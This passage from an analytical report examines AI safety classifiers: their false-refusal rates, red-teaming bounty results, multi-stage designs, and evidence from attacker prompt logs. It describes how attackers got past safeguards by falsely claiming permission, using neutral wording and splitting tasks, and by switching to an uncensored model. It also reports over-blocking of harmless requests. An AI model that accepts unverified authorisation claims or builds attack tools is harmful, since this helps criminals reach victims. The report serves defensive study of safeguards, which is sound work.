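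A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000. The researchers measured it between December 2025 and January 2026 by running the classifier on real traffic in the background. The rate includes any harmful requests that the system was right to stop, so the share it wrongly refused must be lower. They compare it with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but separate classifiers had already reached 0.073% in the newer tests, so most of the improvement came before the exchange classifier and the probe. The rate may also be higher than average among scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

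In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got the final version to answer all eight questions. Participants in the reward programme also found no such method against the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. When participants in a reward programme find no such method, the result is therefore better evidence about ordinary attackers than about the most capable ones. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system.

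OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute examines only what the first selects. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic. Cunningham and colleagues don't report refusal rates or compute use for OpenAI's system, so we can't tell from their paper which design works better. Google DeepMind also described its safeguards as multi-layered when it responded to the poetry results, but it gave no figures for comparison.

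More recent documents show that developers still choose between the two kinds of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, says that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity classifiers because the model had become more capable, so the classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. They trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

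These changes can be large. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time on the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%. Even 5% would be a nuisance in daily work, and it is 100 times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on general traffic. A single refusal rate for the classifiers means little because benchmark tasks and general traffic contain very different requests.

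Developers can make false alarms less annoying by offering something other than a refusal. When the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to the system card, *Claude Fable 5*. A user with a harmless question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

The model underneath the classifiers has not improved in every respect. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions for approved users. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its website.

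Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting similar declines in the previous generation under a reassuring headline. The Norwegian research institute also notes comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Developers run most of these tests on their own products and choose what to emphasise, so the detailed results deserve more weight than the summaries.

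Some of the remaining layers do not examine individual messages. In a risk report, Anthropic lists monitoring after the event, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response to newly discovered attacks. These can limit the damage from a disguise that gets through the first time.

### What attackers type

How much effort an operator should put into detecting disguises depends partly on how often attackers use them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (dated to 4 August by IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*) provides some of the best evidence. Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, collected prompt logs that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' computers. It reports that it "did not encounter any sophisticated encoding". Most attackers simply claimed that they owned the target or had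 permission to test it, and the models often accepted this without proof.

The report consists of about ten case studies, including a bulk email operation, a network of hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency, and several searches for software vulnerabilities. Talos gives no total number of logs or prompts. One case has no surviving conversation, and in others the team could not tell whether the person was a criminal or an authorised tester. The sample includes no attackers who deleted their logs and no people who ask a chatbot for help with weapons or drugs.

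Ten cases are too few to show that disguises are rare. Even if Talos had picked them at random, finding no encoding in ten cases would be compatible with up to about 26% of attackers using it. Attackers also had little reason to scramble words when a plain claim of permission worked. If developers start to demand proof of permission, some attackers may turn to disguises.

Some attackers did use indirect wording. The people behind one attack toolkit used neutral verbs in its instructions and divided the work into small tasks, and Talos found little or no evidence that the models objected. This is much simpler than a poem, but it has the same effect on a filter that looks for alarming words. Google Cloud reports that people who misuse Gemini often use another simple approach, giving the model the role of a security expert.

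In some cases the models resisted by asking for written authorisation or refusing to continue, although one did so only after it had supplied a working tool. In another case, someone responded to a refusal by switching to an uncensored model, which completed the task. A developer's layers of protection can't help once someone has moved to a model without them.

A false claim of permission misrepresents the purpose of a request but leaves its text and meaning visible. An honest security tester might send the same words and need the same answer. Better anagram detection would not have stopped the people who relied on such claims, and a check on the answer that stopped them would also have blocked the honest tester. Developers can instead verify who is asking, as Anthropic does when it gives approved organisations access to Mythos 5.1. The model's own judgement is a weaker safeguard, since the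 September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.
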